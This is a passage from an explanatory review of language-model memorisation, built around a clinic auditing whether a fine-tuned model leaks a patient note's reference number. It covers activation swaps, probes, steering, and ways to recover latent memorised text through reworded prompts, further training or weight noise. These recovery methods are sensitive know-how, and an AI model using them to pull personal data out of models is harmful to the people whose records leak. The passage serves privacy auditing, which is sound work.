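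Du and colleagues present this as evidence that memorisation and general ability share the same mechanisms. But their swap on the sums removed the memorised answers and left the ability to add intact, as we would expect if the two were separable. The swap can't be used to delete memorised answers from a model, because it needs the earlier model's activations for every input. A wrong sum is also more like the clinic's random reference number than like the sentence around it. The models had only four or eight layers, and the tests covered just the first token of each answer.

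### Does memorised text sit in separable parts?

The dispute is partly about what "separable" means. Researchers can often find components that matter for recall. Lasy and colleagues, for example, cite Stoehr and colleagues (2024), who found one attention head in GPT-Neo 125M that focuses on rare tokens and plays a large part in recall. It is much harder to find components that researchers can remove without otherwise harming the model.

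Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found that how cleanly memorised text can be removed depends on the kind of text. They trained one model on 100 children's stories that each appeared 128 times, and another on 100 stories with random strings attached, repeated equally often. They used two existing methods to find and switch off the neurons most responsible for the repeated text. One method removed the random strings well, with little damage to the rest of the model, but neither removed the ordinary stories cleanly. They also proved that, in a simplified linear model, training favours solutions that reuse general features to store a text. This suggests the clinic could remove a reference number more easily than the sentence before it, though five digits in an ordinary note are less unusual than a long random string.

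Some memorisation may not rely on general ability. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that a large share of memorisation in Pythia happens very early in pretraining, before basic generalisation appears. Those memories can't have depended on mature language skills when they first formed. Huang and colleagues found that later checkpoints memorised longer stretches of newly planted text. Both results can be true if later training makes storage more efficient, or if the early memories are of simpler, highly repeated text.

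Lasy and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a small circuit triggers recall while the stored text is spread through the model. This would explain why recall is easy to interrupt but the text is hard to delete. It remains a guess, given the doubts about their circuits.

Ghosal and colleagues instead tried to train models so that memorised text would be separable. They first let repeated texts change only a reserved group of neurons and all other texts change only the remaining neurons. The model learned language less well because the repeated texts did not train most of its neurons. Removing the reserved neurons did further damage because the rest of the model had come to depend on them.

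Their second method, which gives the paper its name, works better. About 70% of the MLP neurons are active for every text. The others are "sinks", and each text has an identifier that switches on its own fixed subset of them. Training on other texts seldom overwrites the information stored in a text's sinks, while text-specific information in the shared neurons tends to fade between repetitions. After training, the researchers switch off all the sinks. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, this closed at least half of the gap in loss between the repeated stories and unseen ones, without reducing general performance.

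This shows that training can separate memorised text from general ability, but not that ordinary training does. The separation was incomplete, and the researchers measured it by loss rather than by testing whether a determined attacker could still extract the stories. The method also needs consistent identifiers for repeated texts. It tolerated errors in 10% of the identifiers but not in 50%, so a clinic with many unrecognised near copies might get little benefit.

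### Why the teacher is a poor guide to the student

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) give reasons to doubt that the states that produce a text in a teacher have similar counterparts in its student. They compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with its six-layer distilled version, DistilGPT2, on a task where the model has to continue a series of numbers.

The student had reorganised much of the teacher's circuit. One MLP in the student seemed to combine the functions of two in the teacher. The student had no counterpart to the teacher's attention head that detected repeated items, or to an MLP that had pushed the teacher towards wrong answers. It also relied more on each of the components it kept. The table shows how much the preference for the right answer fell when the researchers disabled the main attention head for each function.

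| Function | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Moving them to the final position | −42% | −73% |
| Working out the next number | −35% | −78% |

They found similar patterns in two other pairs of models but didn't study memorised text, which might survive distillation in a more recognisable form or not at all. Still, an auditor who has found the clinic's number in layer 9 of a 12-layer teacher has little reason to expect it in any particular layer of a six-layer student, and has to search the student separately. A larger drop in the student also doesn't prove that it stores the number in one place, because students may just have fewer backups for everything.

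### Maps between models of different widths

In the main experiment by Borkar and colleagues, each state is a list of 5,120 numbers in the teacher and 2,048 in the student, so nobody can copy one straight into the other. The auditor first has to learn a map from teacher states to student states, usually a linear one:

$$h_{\text{student}} \approx W h_{\text{teacher}} + b$$

Here *W* contains about 10.5 million weights, enough to store a good deal of text. A linear map with 5,120 inputs can match any targets on up to 5,120 examples, as long as no example is a linear combination of the others. If the auditor fits the map on 1,000 teacher states that include those from the clinic note, the map can learn to turn the note's state into whatever student state produces "5". The swap would then succeed even if the teacher had never stored the number.

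How the auditor fits the map also matters. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes two options: matching the second model's states by least squares, or training the map until the combined model gives the right outputs. Training on outputs can teach the map to supply the answer itself. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, saw signs of this in image classifiers. Their learned maps gave high accuracy even when they fed a late layer of one network into an early layer of another. They suspect that the maps produced states different from those the second network normally receives, but that led to the same result.

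*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) recommends simple maps for this reason, such as one linear map for all tokens. More flexible maps make a successful swap almost meaningless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports swaps that gave the predicted result more than 80% of the time in untrained networks with random weights, because a non-linear map produced that result.

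A simple map between two models' internal states may fail even when it fits well. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, mapped states from Pythia 160M into Pythia 410M. The mapped states pointed in nearly the same direction as the real ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Zhang and Xin then inserted the mapped states into the larger model while it answered 396 questions.

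| State inserted into the larger model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None, or its own state | 8.8% |
| Mapped state | 0.3% |
| Mapped state, rescaled to the right size | 0.8% |
| Mapped state from a different question | 0.6% |
| Random vector of the right size | 0.0% |

The mapped state did no better than one from the wrong question, so the map carried almost no information specific to the question. A high average similarity can be misleading when the states in a layer have much in common, because a map can score well by reproducing only the common part. The larger model was already bad at the task, so a benefit would have been hard to see. Still, if a mapped state from the clinic's teacher fails to make the student recite the number, the map may be the reason.

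Broad tendencies seem to transfer between models more easily than exact details. Researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding a direction, called a steering vector, to its internal states. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes linear maps that carry these vectors from a small model to a larger one. A steering vector only has to push the output roughly the right way, whereas a five-digit number is wrong if any digit is wrong.

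### Controls for a teacher-to-student swap

The auditor should first copy the student's own state back into the student. If the output changes, the code is faulty. Zhang and Xin ran this check, and their results matched exactly. The other controls test different explanations for why a swap appears to work.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Insert a random vector of the right size | Any large disturbance at that point changes the output |
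| Insert the state from an unrelated text | The state doesn't have to come from the note |
| Repeat the swap with a similar text that the teacher hasn't memorised | The swap transfers ordinary predictions, or words from the prompt |
| Fit the map only on other texts | The map has learned the answer |
| Repeat the swap with an unexposed teacher | The teacher's training on the note made no difference |

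*PRISM* (2026) gives an example of fitting a map on other texts. It describes a method for transferring directions linked to harmful requests from a small model to a larger one. The researchers fitted the map only on harmless inputs, with separate sets for fitting, choosing between maps and checking the result. For the clinic, the fitting texts should also exclude near copies of the note and anything else that contains the reference number. The auditor should fit a separate map for the unexposed teacher on the same texts.

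Even with all these controls, a successful swap shows only that the student can use a state in which the teacher has already retrieved the number. The student may have stored nothing. To test what the student inherited, the auditor can swap states between two students, one distilled from the exposed teacher and the other from the unexposed one. If both students started from the same weights and were trained in the same way, their states should be similar enough to swap without a map, as in Huang and colleagues' paired models.

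Suppose the student of the exposed teacher gives the first digit a probability of 0.60, and the student of the unexposed teacher gives it 0.15. If copying one state from the first student into the second raises the probability to 0.50, that state accounts for 78% of the increase caused by the teacher's exposure. The auditor would still have to repeat the test for the other four digits.

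## Reading traces of memorisation from hidden states

Activation replacement relies on changes in a model's output, so it reveals little when the clinic's model gives the reference number almost no probability. An auditor can still train a probe to distinguish the model's internal states for memorised texts from those for unmemorised ones. But the two sets of texts also differ in other ways, including their wording, so the probe may detect those differences instead of memorisation.

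### From one pair of texts to several

Suppose the auditor compares the clinic note with an invented note that ends "Advised ice and paracetamol. Ref". A linear probe multiplies each number in a state by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold. The notes contain different words, so their states differ in any model, and a probe with hundreds or thousands of weights can easily separate them. It would do so just as well in a model that had never trained on either note. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained probes on single pairs of this kind and got perfect accuracy on every model they tested.

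They therefore test each probe on a memorised text that was not in the probe's own training data. The probe can succeed only if the states of several memorised texts have something in common. Their leave-one-out test has four steps:

1. They collect a few texts that the model has memorised, mostly software licences and web boilerplate. For Pythia 70M, a text qualifies if its average log-probability is above −2.0 nats per token.
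2. For each text they write a paraphrase in the same register that the model doesn't reproduce. The MIT licence begins "Permission is hereby granted", and its paraphrase begins "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions".
3. They put 24 neutral openings in front of every text and record the state at the last token after each layer.
4. They set aside one memorised text and its paraphrase, train the probe on the other pairs, and test it on the 48 states from the pair they set aside. They repeat this for every pair and average the accuracy.

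They compare the result with two nulls, which are the same test run where there is no memorisation to find. In one, they shuffle the labels "memorised" and "paraphrase" before training the probe, which should bring accuracy down to about 50%. In the other, they replace the memorised texts with a second set of paraphrases. The probe then has to separate two sets of unmemorised texts, so its accuracy shows how far differences in wording alone can take it. Subtracting this from the accuracy on memorised texts gives the gap at layer *d*:

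$$g_d = A_d(\text{memorised v. paraphrase}) - A_d(\text{paraphrase v. second paraphrase})$$

After the last layer of Pythia 70M, the two accuracies are 0.992 and 0.455, a gap of 0.537. The average gap was positive in all three models.

| Model | Memorised texts | Mean gap over layers | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 8 | +0.347 | +0.537 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 7 | +0.191 | +0.449 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | +0.297 | +0.471 |

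In the middle layers, the paraphrase null reached about 0.7 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 in Mistral 7B. An auditor who compared the probe only with chance would have counted a difference in wording as memorisation.

### What the nulls miss

Rupa and Andy ran the test on an untrained, randomly initialised Pythia 70M and found a mean gap of +0.188, compared with +0.323 for the trained model on the same seven texts. The untrained model had memorised nothing, so its gap should have been zero, but nearly three fifths of the average gap was present without training.

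The paraphrases are a likely reason. The second paraphrase of the MIT licence begins "Authorization is hereby withheld", so both paraphrases turn a permission into a refusal. Comparing them with each other doesn't show how the original differs from both. If other paraphrases in the set share such changes in meaning, a probe can learn to recognise rewritten text.

Rupa and Andy rely instead on where in the model the gap appears. In the untrained model, it was largest after the first layer (+0.327) and had disappeared by the last (−0.042). In the trained model, it peaked at +0.643 after the fourth layer and was still +0.241 after the last. This is reasonable evidence that training adds something in the deeper layers, but the peak overstates how much. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so the paraphrase null at the peak was at most 0.357, well below chance (0.5). A probe trained on only six pairs can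 easily score below chance, and subtracting such a low score makes the gap larger. Measured against chance, the probe's advantage was at most 0.5.

Other controls give mixed results. A probe on GPT-2 Medium labelled only 14.9% of 19 unmemorised legal passages as memorised, so it wasn't simply detecting legal language. But when Rupa and Andy matched memorised and control texts on vocabulary, accuracy on Pythia 70M was only 0.59 to 0.73.

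They also ran a larger test with 30 documents from Pythia's training data, and the gap peaked at +0.413. They chose these documents because the model predicted 98% of their tokens correctly, compared with 35% for the controls. The controls came from the same training data, so the probe was separating text the model predicts well from text it predicts badly, rather than trained text from untrained text. Of the 30 documents, 28 were from GitHub, where much of the text is boilerplate.

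The clinic could avoid most of these problems by running the same probe test on the same notes in both its fine-tuned model and a control model. The wording would be identical, so any advantage from it should largely cancel out.

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, add another useful check, a classifier that uses only the text and its surface statistics. Their probes separated pretraining texts from later texts in Qwen2-7B with an AUC of up to 0.78, well above the text-only classifier. However, the probes may have picked up differences in subject matter between the older and newer texts that word counts miss. The signal was weak on data from a later training stage of Tulu 3, an open chat model, where the AUC never exceeded 0.61. That stage is closer to what the clinic does.

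Auditors also have to watch for accuracy far below 50%. Rupa and Andy trained Pythia 70M to remove the difference that their probe relied on. A new probe then misclassified every text it was tested on, for an accuracy of 0.000. Reversing its answers would make every one correct, so this score does not show complete erasure. Rupa and Andy therefore report whichever is larger, the accuracy or one minus the accuracy. With seven texts, this correction raises the average score of a probe that has learned nothing to 0.656. If the auditor also picks the best of five layers, 5% of probes trained on shuffled labels score about 0.93 or more. A probe result from a handful of texts therefore means little unless it is compared with a null computed in exactly the same way.

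### Readable information that recall doesn't need

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present in a state, not that the model uses it. In a task from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), the model had to pick the right value from several candidates. When it answered wrongly, a probe on its final-layer state still found the right value 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

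Rupa and Andy tested whether recall uses the information that their probe reads. The probe's weights define a direction $\hat w$ in the space of possible states, and they removed each state's component along it:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

A state with a component of 4 in this direction would end up with 0, and its components at right angles to that direction would stay the same. They did this after the fourth layer of Pythia 70M. The gap there fell from +0.643 to +0.161, but the model still reproduced the memorised texts. Their log-probability dropped by only 0.053 to 0.116 nats per token, compared with 0.025 for unseen text.

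Over 50 tokens, these losses would make an exact copy 14 to 330 times less probable, which could move a borderline text below the threshold for probabilistic extraction. But if this direction had been essential to recall, the losses should have been far larger.

This result is also to be expected, because the direction is common to texts as different as the MIT licence and "Lorem ipsum" and so can't specify the next word of either. At most it could turn recall on, and the words themselves would have to come from elsewhere.

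The experiment is a version of amnesic probing, a method from *Amnesic Probing* (2020) that removes a piece of information from a model's states and measures how its behaviour changes. According to *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), a full test asks four questions:

- Do the states contain the information?
- Does the model do worse without it?
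- Does it do worse than after losing the same amount of random information?
- Does putting the information back restore performance?

Rupa and Andy's projection answers the first two. But they did not remove a random direction of the same size for comparison, so it is unclear whether the loss of up to 0.116 nats had anything to do with memorisation. Part of the gap also survived the removal at the fourth layer, and by the sixth the model had partly rebuilt the signal from what remained. Recall may have used some of this remaining signal. The result shows that the model can recite without this direction at this layer, which is narrower than Rupa and Andy's conclusion that recall and the readable signal occupy separable directions.

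### A student that imitates a clean teacher

In a distillation experiment from the same paper, recall disappeared but the probe signal mostly remained. Rupa and Andy used a four-layer transformer with about 810,000 weights, trained on text made from 43 characters. It had memorised secret continuations for nine prefixes, and nine other prefixes served as controls. The teacher was a second network of the same design, trained on all 18 prefixes with a new random continuation each time, so it had no fixed continuations to memorise.

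Rupa and Andy used the memorising model itself as the student and trained it to match the clean teacher's next-token probabilities on data that never included the secrets. The probability of the secret fell from 0.98 to 0.000026, while perplexity on held-out text hardly changed, going from 1.403 to 1.405. They then ran the leave-one-out probe on all three models.

| Layer | Before distillation | After distillation | Clean teacher |
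|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.661 |
| 1 | 0.739 | 0.733 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.883 | 0.867 | 0.633 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.922 | 0.589 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.533 |

At the third layer, the student scored 0.922 and its teacher 0.589. The student's internal states still resembled those it had before distillation, even though its outputs had come to resemble the teacher's.

This makes sense because the distillation loss depends only on the outputs. Once the student's predictions match the teacher's, nothing pushes its earlier layers to change further. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in ordinary fine-tuning, where behaviour changes quickly and internal representations drift slowly.

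The student had memorised the secrets before distillation began and the teacher hadn't, so the trace was already in the student's weights. The experiment therefore doesn't show that distillation passes on a hidden trace. Testing that would require students that had never seen the secrets, some distilled from teachers that had seen them and some from teachers that hadn't.

The evidence has other weaknesses. The difference between 0.922 and 0.589 is equivalent to six of the 18 prefixes. The teacher started from different random weights, so some of the difference between the two models may have nothing to do with the secrets. The paper labels the probability of 0.000026 as a minimum. If that means the lowest probability among the nine secrets, the student may give some of the others a higher probability. The probe only separates prefixes that once had a fixed continuation from prefixes that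 didn't, so it can't show that the student still holds the continuation itself.

If the clinic wants to clean up a model that has already trained on patient notes, distilling a clean teacher into it may stop it from reciting the notes but leave much of its internal structure in place. Starting the student from a checkpoint that never trained on the notes would be safer.

### Steering along a probe's direction

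An earlier probe study, *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (Slonski, 2024), found that intervening on the probe's direction did stop recall. Slonski began with 100 texts that Pythia 1B had memorised, such as speeches, Bible passages and licences, and matched each with a similar text that it hadn't. One neuron separated the two groups especially reliably, and Slonski used it to label two million tokens from a general web dataset, then trained probes on those labels. The probes were 99.9% accurate on this data, partly because they had learned to reproduce the neuron's labels. Accuracy was also close to 100% on texts from matched sources.

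To suppress recall, Slonski subtracted a multiple of the squared projection onto the probe's direction:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat w)^2\,\hat w$$

Before the intervention, the model completed Martin Luther King's "one day live in a" with "nation". Afterwards, its most likely completions were "house" (22%) and "place" (11%). The loss on memorised texts rose to the level of unmemorised texts, whose loss barely changed. Slonski concludes that the probes had found features that cause recall.

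This seems to contradict Rupa and Andy, but both results may be correct because the interventions are very different, and the models and probes differ too. Rupa and Andy removed one direction after one layer. Slonski intervened at many points in the model and used a genetic algorithm to choose the strength at each, aiming to raise the loss on memorised text and leave other text alone. The squared term also does more than remove the component. With α = 1, it changes a component of 3 to −6, far from its normal value. A search with that much freedom might disrupt recall along many directions, and Slonski did not run the same search along random directions as a control.

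Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, don't assume that the direction best for detecting recall is also best for stopping it. They use a probe direction *u* to decide when to intervene and a separate steering direction *v* to decide how. In the basic version,

$$h' = h - \beta\,(u\cdot h)\,v \quad\text{whenever } |u\cdot h| > \varepsilon$$

and the state is left alone otherwise.

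To find the directions, they look for tokens that get a higher probability from the model than from a reference model with less exposure to the text. In a test on Pythia 6.9B, this type of comparison had an AUC of 0.95 for identifying the tokens that had gained most from being in the training data. The model's confidence had an AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing. This is a reason for caution about Slonski's starting texts, which counted as memorised because the model predicted them with very high confidence.

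The method reduced exact recall in Pythia 6.9B from 89.3% of the test sequences to 7.0%, but perplexity on other text rose from 19.5 to 29.2. The probe also often responds to text that isn't memorised. In Pythia 2.8B, it triggered at least one intervention in 96.9% of memorised sequences and 78.4% of ordinary ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on maths problems, it triggered in every sequence, memorised or ordinary. That model's recall fell from 99.7% to 53.8%, and its accuracy on a set of unseen problems fell from 98.2% to 77.7%.

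One of their experiments resembles the clinic's situation. They mixed three copies each of 100 invented customer records into the fine-tuning data and trained for six epochs. Without steering, 77% of the records were fully extractable. Strong steering cut this to 1% but also reduced accuracy on maths problems from 61% to 22%. With eight copies of each record, 84% remained extractable even under strong steering. So steering can suppress recall even when the probe has not isolated it, and steering removes nothing from the weights.

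Dai and colleagues also found that a direction in the hidden states can separate trained from unseen texts but have little effect when added to those states. In their fine-tuned model, this direction was very stable, with a similarity of 0.96 between estimates from resampled data. Adding it at one layer had no clear effect on membership inference, and adding it at four layers raised the AUC only to 0.60.

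### Does familiarity mean that a text can be recovered?

A probe that works across many texts detects, at best, a general sign of familiarity. Slonski's own tests show that this sign can appear without recall. The probe gave an unmemorised speech a score of 0.2 out of 100 at layer 9. When Slonski placed five memorised speeches before it, the score for its opening tokens rose to 52, but the model's predictions hardly changed and the speech was no easier to recover.

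Slonski also examined 1,000 sequences that the probe had marked as memorised although the model predicted them badly on average. About 79% were mostly familiar text with a few surprising tokens, typically web templates with a different name or specification filled in. Another 18% were short disclaimers and phrases such as "Click here to". A clinic note fits the template pattern. The probe could mark it as familiar because of "Advised rest and ibuprofen. Ref", even though the model could not predict the number that came next.

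The mark can also be absent when recall is nearly perfect. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia 70M on a secret string until it gave each token a probability of about 99%. They then applied a probe trained on texts that the model had memorised in pretraining. Its accuracy on the secret was 0.500 at six of the seven depths and 0.521 at the other. A new probe trained on five such secrets scored 0.514 on the held-out secret, below the null of 0.683. An auditor who relied on such a probe would have cleared the model. The experiment covers one small model, but it is the most direct test of whether the probe works on fine-tuned text.

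Probes trained to read the content are more informative. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, studied models after unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular information. For each layer, they trained a new copy of the model's output step on 80% of the questions about the removed material and tested it on the other 20%. One question was about the year a television presenter hosted a stag party. Three unlearned versions of Llama 2 7B answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the probes at layer 28 gave the correct answer, 2005, for all three.

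A correct year is much better evidence of stored content than a familiarity score. But the new output step has about 131 million weights, and it may learn things from the training questions that help it answer test questions about the same articles. Running the same probe on a model that never trained on the articles would show how many answers it could get right anyway. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) shows that this baseline can be high in image classifiers. After four unlearning methods, probes recognised 70–83% of images from the "forgotten" class. In a model retrained without that class, a probe recognised 45.1%, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

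Dai and colleagues compare what a probe can read with what the model's own output step can read. They calculate two scores at each layer:

$$D = L_0 - L_{\text{probe}}, \qquad U = L_0 - L_{\text{output}}$$

$L_0$ is the average loss when predicting the next token from token frequencies alone. $L_{\text{probe}}$ is the loss of a linear probe that predicts the token from the state, and $L_{\text{output}}$ is the loss when the model's final output step works directly on that state. For a random digit, $L_0$ is 2.3. If the other losses are 0.8 and 1.6, then *D* is 2.3 − 0.8 = 1.5 and *U* is 2.3 − 1.6 = 0.7, so the state contains information about the digit that the output step can't yet read. Dai and colleagues call *U* "used" information, but *U* doesn't test causation, because later layers may use information in a form that the output step can't read.

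They then apply difference-in-differences to both scores. After they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on maths problems, *U* in the deep layers rose by 0.182 nats more for the trained problems than for unseen ones, while *D* rose by only 0.042 more. Fine-tuning therefore had a larger effect on what the model's outputs revealed than on what the probe could find. The linear probe may have missed some information, but this experiment gives no evidence that the model holds a large amount of information that its outputs don't reveal. A simple loss-based membership attack on the same model had an AUC of 0.908 after two epochs.

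To look for the reference numbers themselves, the clinic could train a probe on 900 of its training notes to predict the first digit from the state at "Ref", then test it on 100 others. It would repeat the test on a control model fine-tuned without those 100 notes. If the probe got 60% of the digits right in the clinic's model and 10% in the control, the states in the clinic's model would contain information about the numbers. If it got 10% in both, a high familiarity score on the same notes would not be evidence that anyone could recover the numbers.

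## What a failure to recall does and does not establish

Suppose the clinic tests its fine-tuned model and the reference number never appears. This puts an upper limit on how often the model produces the number under the test's conditions, but the weights may still hold information about the note. In several experiments, text that had seemed absent came back after researchers changed the prompt, trained the model further or altered its weights. This is latent memorisation, in which a model stores text that ordinary prompts don't bring out.

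### What a run of failures rules out

An auditor gives the model the note's real opening and samples 1,000 continuations, none of which contains 58203. If the model produces the number with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

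Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 1,000 samples, the bound is 0.3%.

Even if the model produces the number in only 0.3% of samples, someone who draws another 1,000 samples has a 95% chance of getting it at least once. To be confident that this chance is no more than 5%, the auditor would need to draw about 58,000 samples without seeing the number. An auditor who has the model's token probabilities can calculate the number's probability directly instead of sampling.

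The rule assumes independent trials, so repeating a greedy test adds nothing. The auditor also has to define a trial. If each trial is one of 1,000 randomly chosen notes, tested once with greedy decoding, and none is extracted, the rule bounds the share of notes that this test can extract. If the clinic trained on 100,000 notes, as many as 300 could still be extractable.

The bound doesn't cover kinds of prompt the auditor didn't try. Suppose one web snippet in a million makes the model produce the note every time, because it contains the note's opening words. An auditor who tries 25,000 random snippets has a 97.5% chance of finding nothing, and will conclude, correctly, that fewer than 0.012% of such snippets work. But an attacker who knows how the note begins can prompt the model with those words instead of choosing snippets at random.

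In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text containing email addresses they had inserted, and prompted it with 25,000 random ten-token snippets from the web. They then deleted every address the model revealed, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data and reran the same prompts. This exposed new addresses at first, but after four rounds no more appeared.

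The rule of three would give a bound of 0.012% of prompts, but even that is doubtful because the last round was not an independent test. The researchers had used the same prompts to decide which addresses to delete. A fresh set of random prompts might have revealed more addresses, and the researchers say that other prompts or sampling methods could.

A failed test is more informative if the auditor knows how often the test detects memorised text. Suppose the auditor thinks there is an even chance that the model memorised the note, and that the test never gives a false positive. If the test detects 90% of memorised notes, a failure lowers the probability to 9%. If it detects only 20%, the probability is still 44%. The auditor can roughly estimate the detection rate by planting canaries in the fine-tuning data that the model sees as many times as the note, although real notes may behave differently.

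### Changed prompts

Huang and colleagues tested how well three methods of removing memorised text work when the prompt changes. They used passages that GPT-Neo 125M had memorised, with the usual 50-token prefix and suffix. The methods were gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the suffix less probable; sparse fine-tuning, which updates only a small part of the weights; and neuron pruning, which switches off selected neurons.

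After applying each method, the researchers tried about 1,000 variants of every prefix. Some variants began or ended at a different point in the passage, and others replaced a word with a similar one. The table shows the average length of the longest match, in tokens.

| Removal method | Original prefix | Shifted prefixes | Reworded prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
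| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

With gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the original prefix still extracted 22% of the suffixes in full, and the shifted prefixes, which include the original, raised this to 56%. The extra 34 points come from the 78% of passages that had seemed to be gone, so changing the prompt recovered about 44% of those passages.

Some of the shifted prefixes contain up to 20 tokens of the suffix, which makes the model's task easier. The reworded prefixes reveal none of the suffix, yet they still lengthened the average match by 11 or 12 tokens after the same two methods. Some gain was likely because the score is the best of many attempts, but a model is very unlikely to produce 50 correct tokens by chance in 1,000 attempts.

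These figures may overstate the problem for the clinic. The removal methods targeted the original prefix, so that prompt was the most likely to fail. If nobody has tried to remove the note from the clinic's model, there is less reason to expect the note's original opening to be less effective than a reworded one at recovering the text.

Neuron pruning held up better, but the pruned model often produced repetitive text when given a changed prefix. A model that can no longer write normally will not reproduce memorised text in any extraction test, so the auditor should also check its output on ordinary prompts.

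### Recall restored by further training

Training a model to follow instructions can hide memorised text without removing it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* compares three versions of Llama 3.1 405B by the share of a book's words that each reproduces across many samples, counting only words in matching runs of five or more.

| Version | Share of the book reproduced |
|---|---|
| Base model | up to 92% |
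| Instruction-tuned model | 10.5–24.5% |
| Instruction-tuned model after further training on other books | 49.7–80.3% |

Some of the matches in the middle row may be coincidences, because five-word runs can be ordinary phrases. But the base model also reproduced passages of up to 2,680 words, which are too long to be coincidences. The further training did not include the tested books, so it is very unlikely to have supplied their wording. An auditor who tested only the instruction-tuned model would have badly underestimated what it had stored.

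How much recall the training restored depended on the text used. In tests on *The Handmaid's Tale* with other models, training on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels restored about as much as training on a contemporary novelist's books. Synthetic stories restored little, and almost no long passages. The paper's explanation is that Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the pretraining data, so training on them helps the model retrieve what it stored then. This is plausible, but style could also explain the difference, since the synthetic stories read much less like published novels than Woolf's books do. Training on new literary fiction that no model has seen would help to separate the two explanations.

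Ordinary fine-tuning can have a similar effect on personal data. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every tenth of training and looked for addresses that the model didn't reveal just after training on them but did reveal later, which they call assisted memorisation. Each address occurred only once in the data. Later in training, these delayed cases outnumbered immediate ones by about three to one.

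To find out what made the addresses extractable later in training, the researchers took four of them and replaced the later training data with fresh text, seven times for each address. The addresses became extractable in only about 36% of these runs. In a larger experiment with 177 delayed addresses, they removed only the later text that shared names with an address, and only 10 addresses remained extractable. About 63 would have remained if removing this text had made no more difference than replacing all the later data. The overlapping names therefore seem to be an important trigger.

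It is less clear how much the model retained from the original exposure. After training on later text about a John McCarthy, a model might write john.mccarthy@gmail.com because many addresses have that form. A control model trained on the later text but never on the address would show how often this happens. The clinic's reference number is a better test case, because nobody can work out random digits from a patient's name.

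A negative result may also not apply to the next version of a model. The same researchers fine-tuned ten models on growing shares of one set of addresses, then sampled from the models and compared them in pairs. In 41 of 45 pairs, the model trained on more addresses revealed more of the addresses that both had trained on. If the clinic adds next year's notes and retrains, it therefore has to test this year's notes again.

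Low perplexity can suggest that a text the model fails to reproduce now may be extractable later. The addresses that were extracted only after the researchers had deleted others already had lower perplexity in the original model than those that were never extracted, so they were probably close to extractable before the deletion.

### Recovering text by adding noise

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, found that small random changes to a model's weights can also recover text the model had failed to recall. They studied texts that appeared once in the training data of Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, excluding any that compressed well. For each text, they gave the model a 32-token prefix and counted the edits needed to turn its output into the next 64 tokens of the text.

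One study classed a text as latent if a Pythia checkpoint's output was more than 50 edits away from it, but the output of a checkpoint from the next 10,000 training steps was within 10. The researchers then went back to the earlier checkpoint, added a little random noise to every weight and generated the text again. They did this 200 times and kept the best result. This recovered latent texts, but not texts the model had trained on without ever reproducing, or texts it had not yet seen.

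Adding noise to the model's weights recovered latent texts that the researchers could not reliably recover by sampling, even with 200 samples at each of four temperatures. If none of the 200 samples at one temperature reproduces a text, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the probability that a sample at that temperature will reproduce it. That bound can be correct even if a slightly different set of weights would produce the text with greedy decoding.

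The unseen texts are a valuable control because they show that picking the best of 200 noisy models doesn't produce arbitrary text. But the researchers selected the latent texts because a later checkpoint could nearly reproduce them, and they didn't select the unseen texts this way. The latent texts also had much lower loss than the others, so some of them may just have been easy to predict. Unseen texts with equally low loss would be a better comparison.

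The published examples add to this doubt. One is a chat program's standard reply telling Spanish speakers which Ubuntu channel to use, and another is a blog's disclaimer about product claims. Both look like text that exists in many slightly different versions. The researchers identified repeats by searching for shared runs of at least 30 tokens, so they could have missed such variants.

*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that noise disrupts memorised sequences more than unmemorised ones, which seems to suggest the opposite. Both findings can be true. Noise usually damages recall that already works, but when recall only just fails, one noisy version in 200 may happen to restore it.

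### Relearning tests

In a relearning test, the auditor trains the model on the text it failed to recall and measures how quickly recall returns. The test needs a control model with no earlier exposure to the text, because any capable model can learn a short text. If the tested model kept some information about the text, it should need less training than the control.

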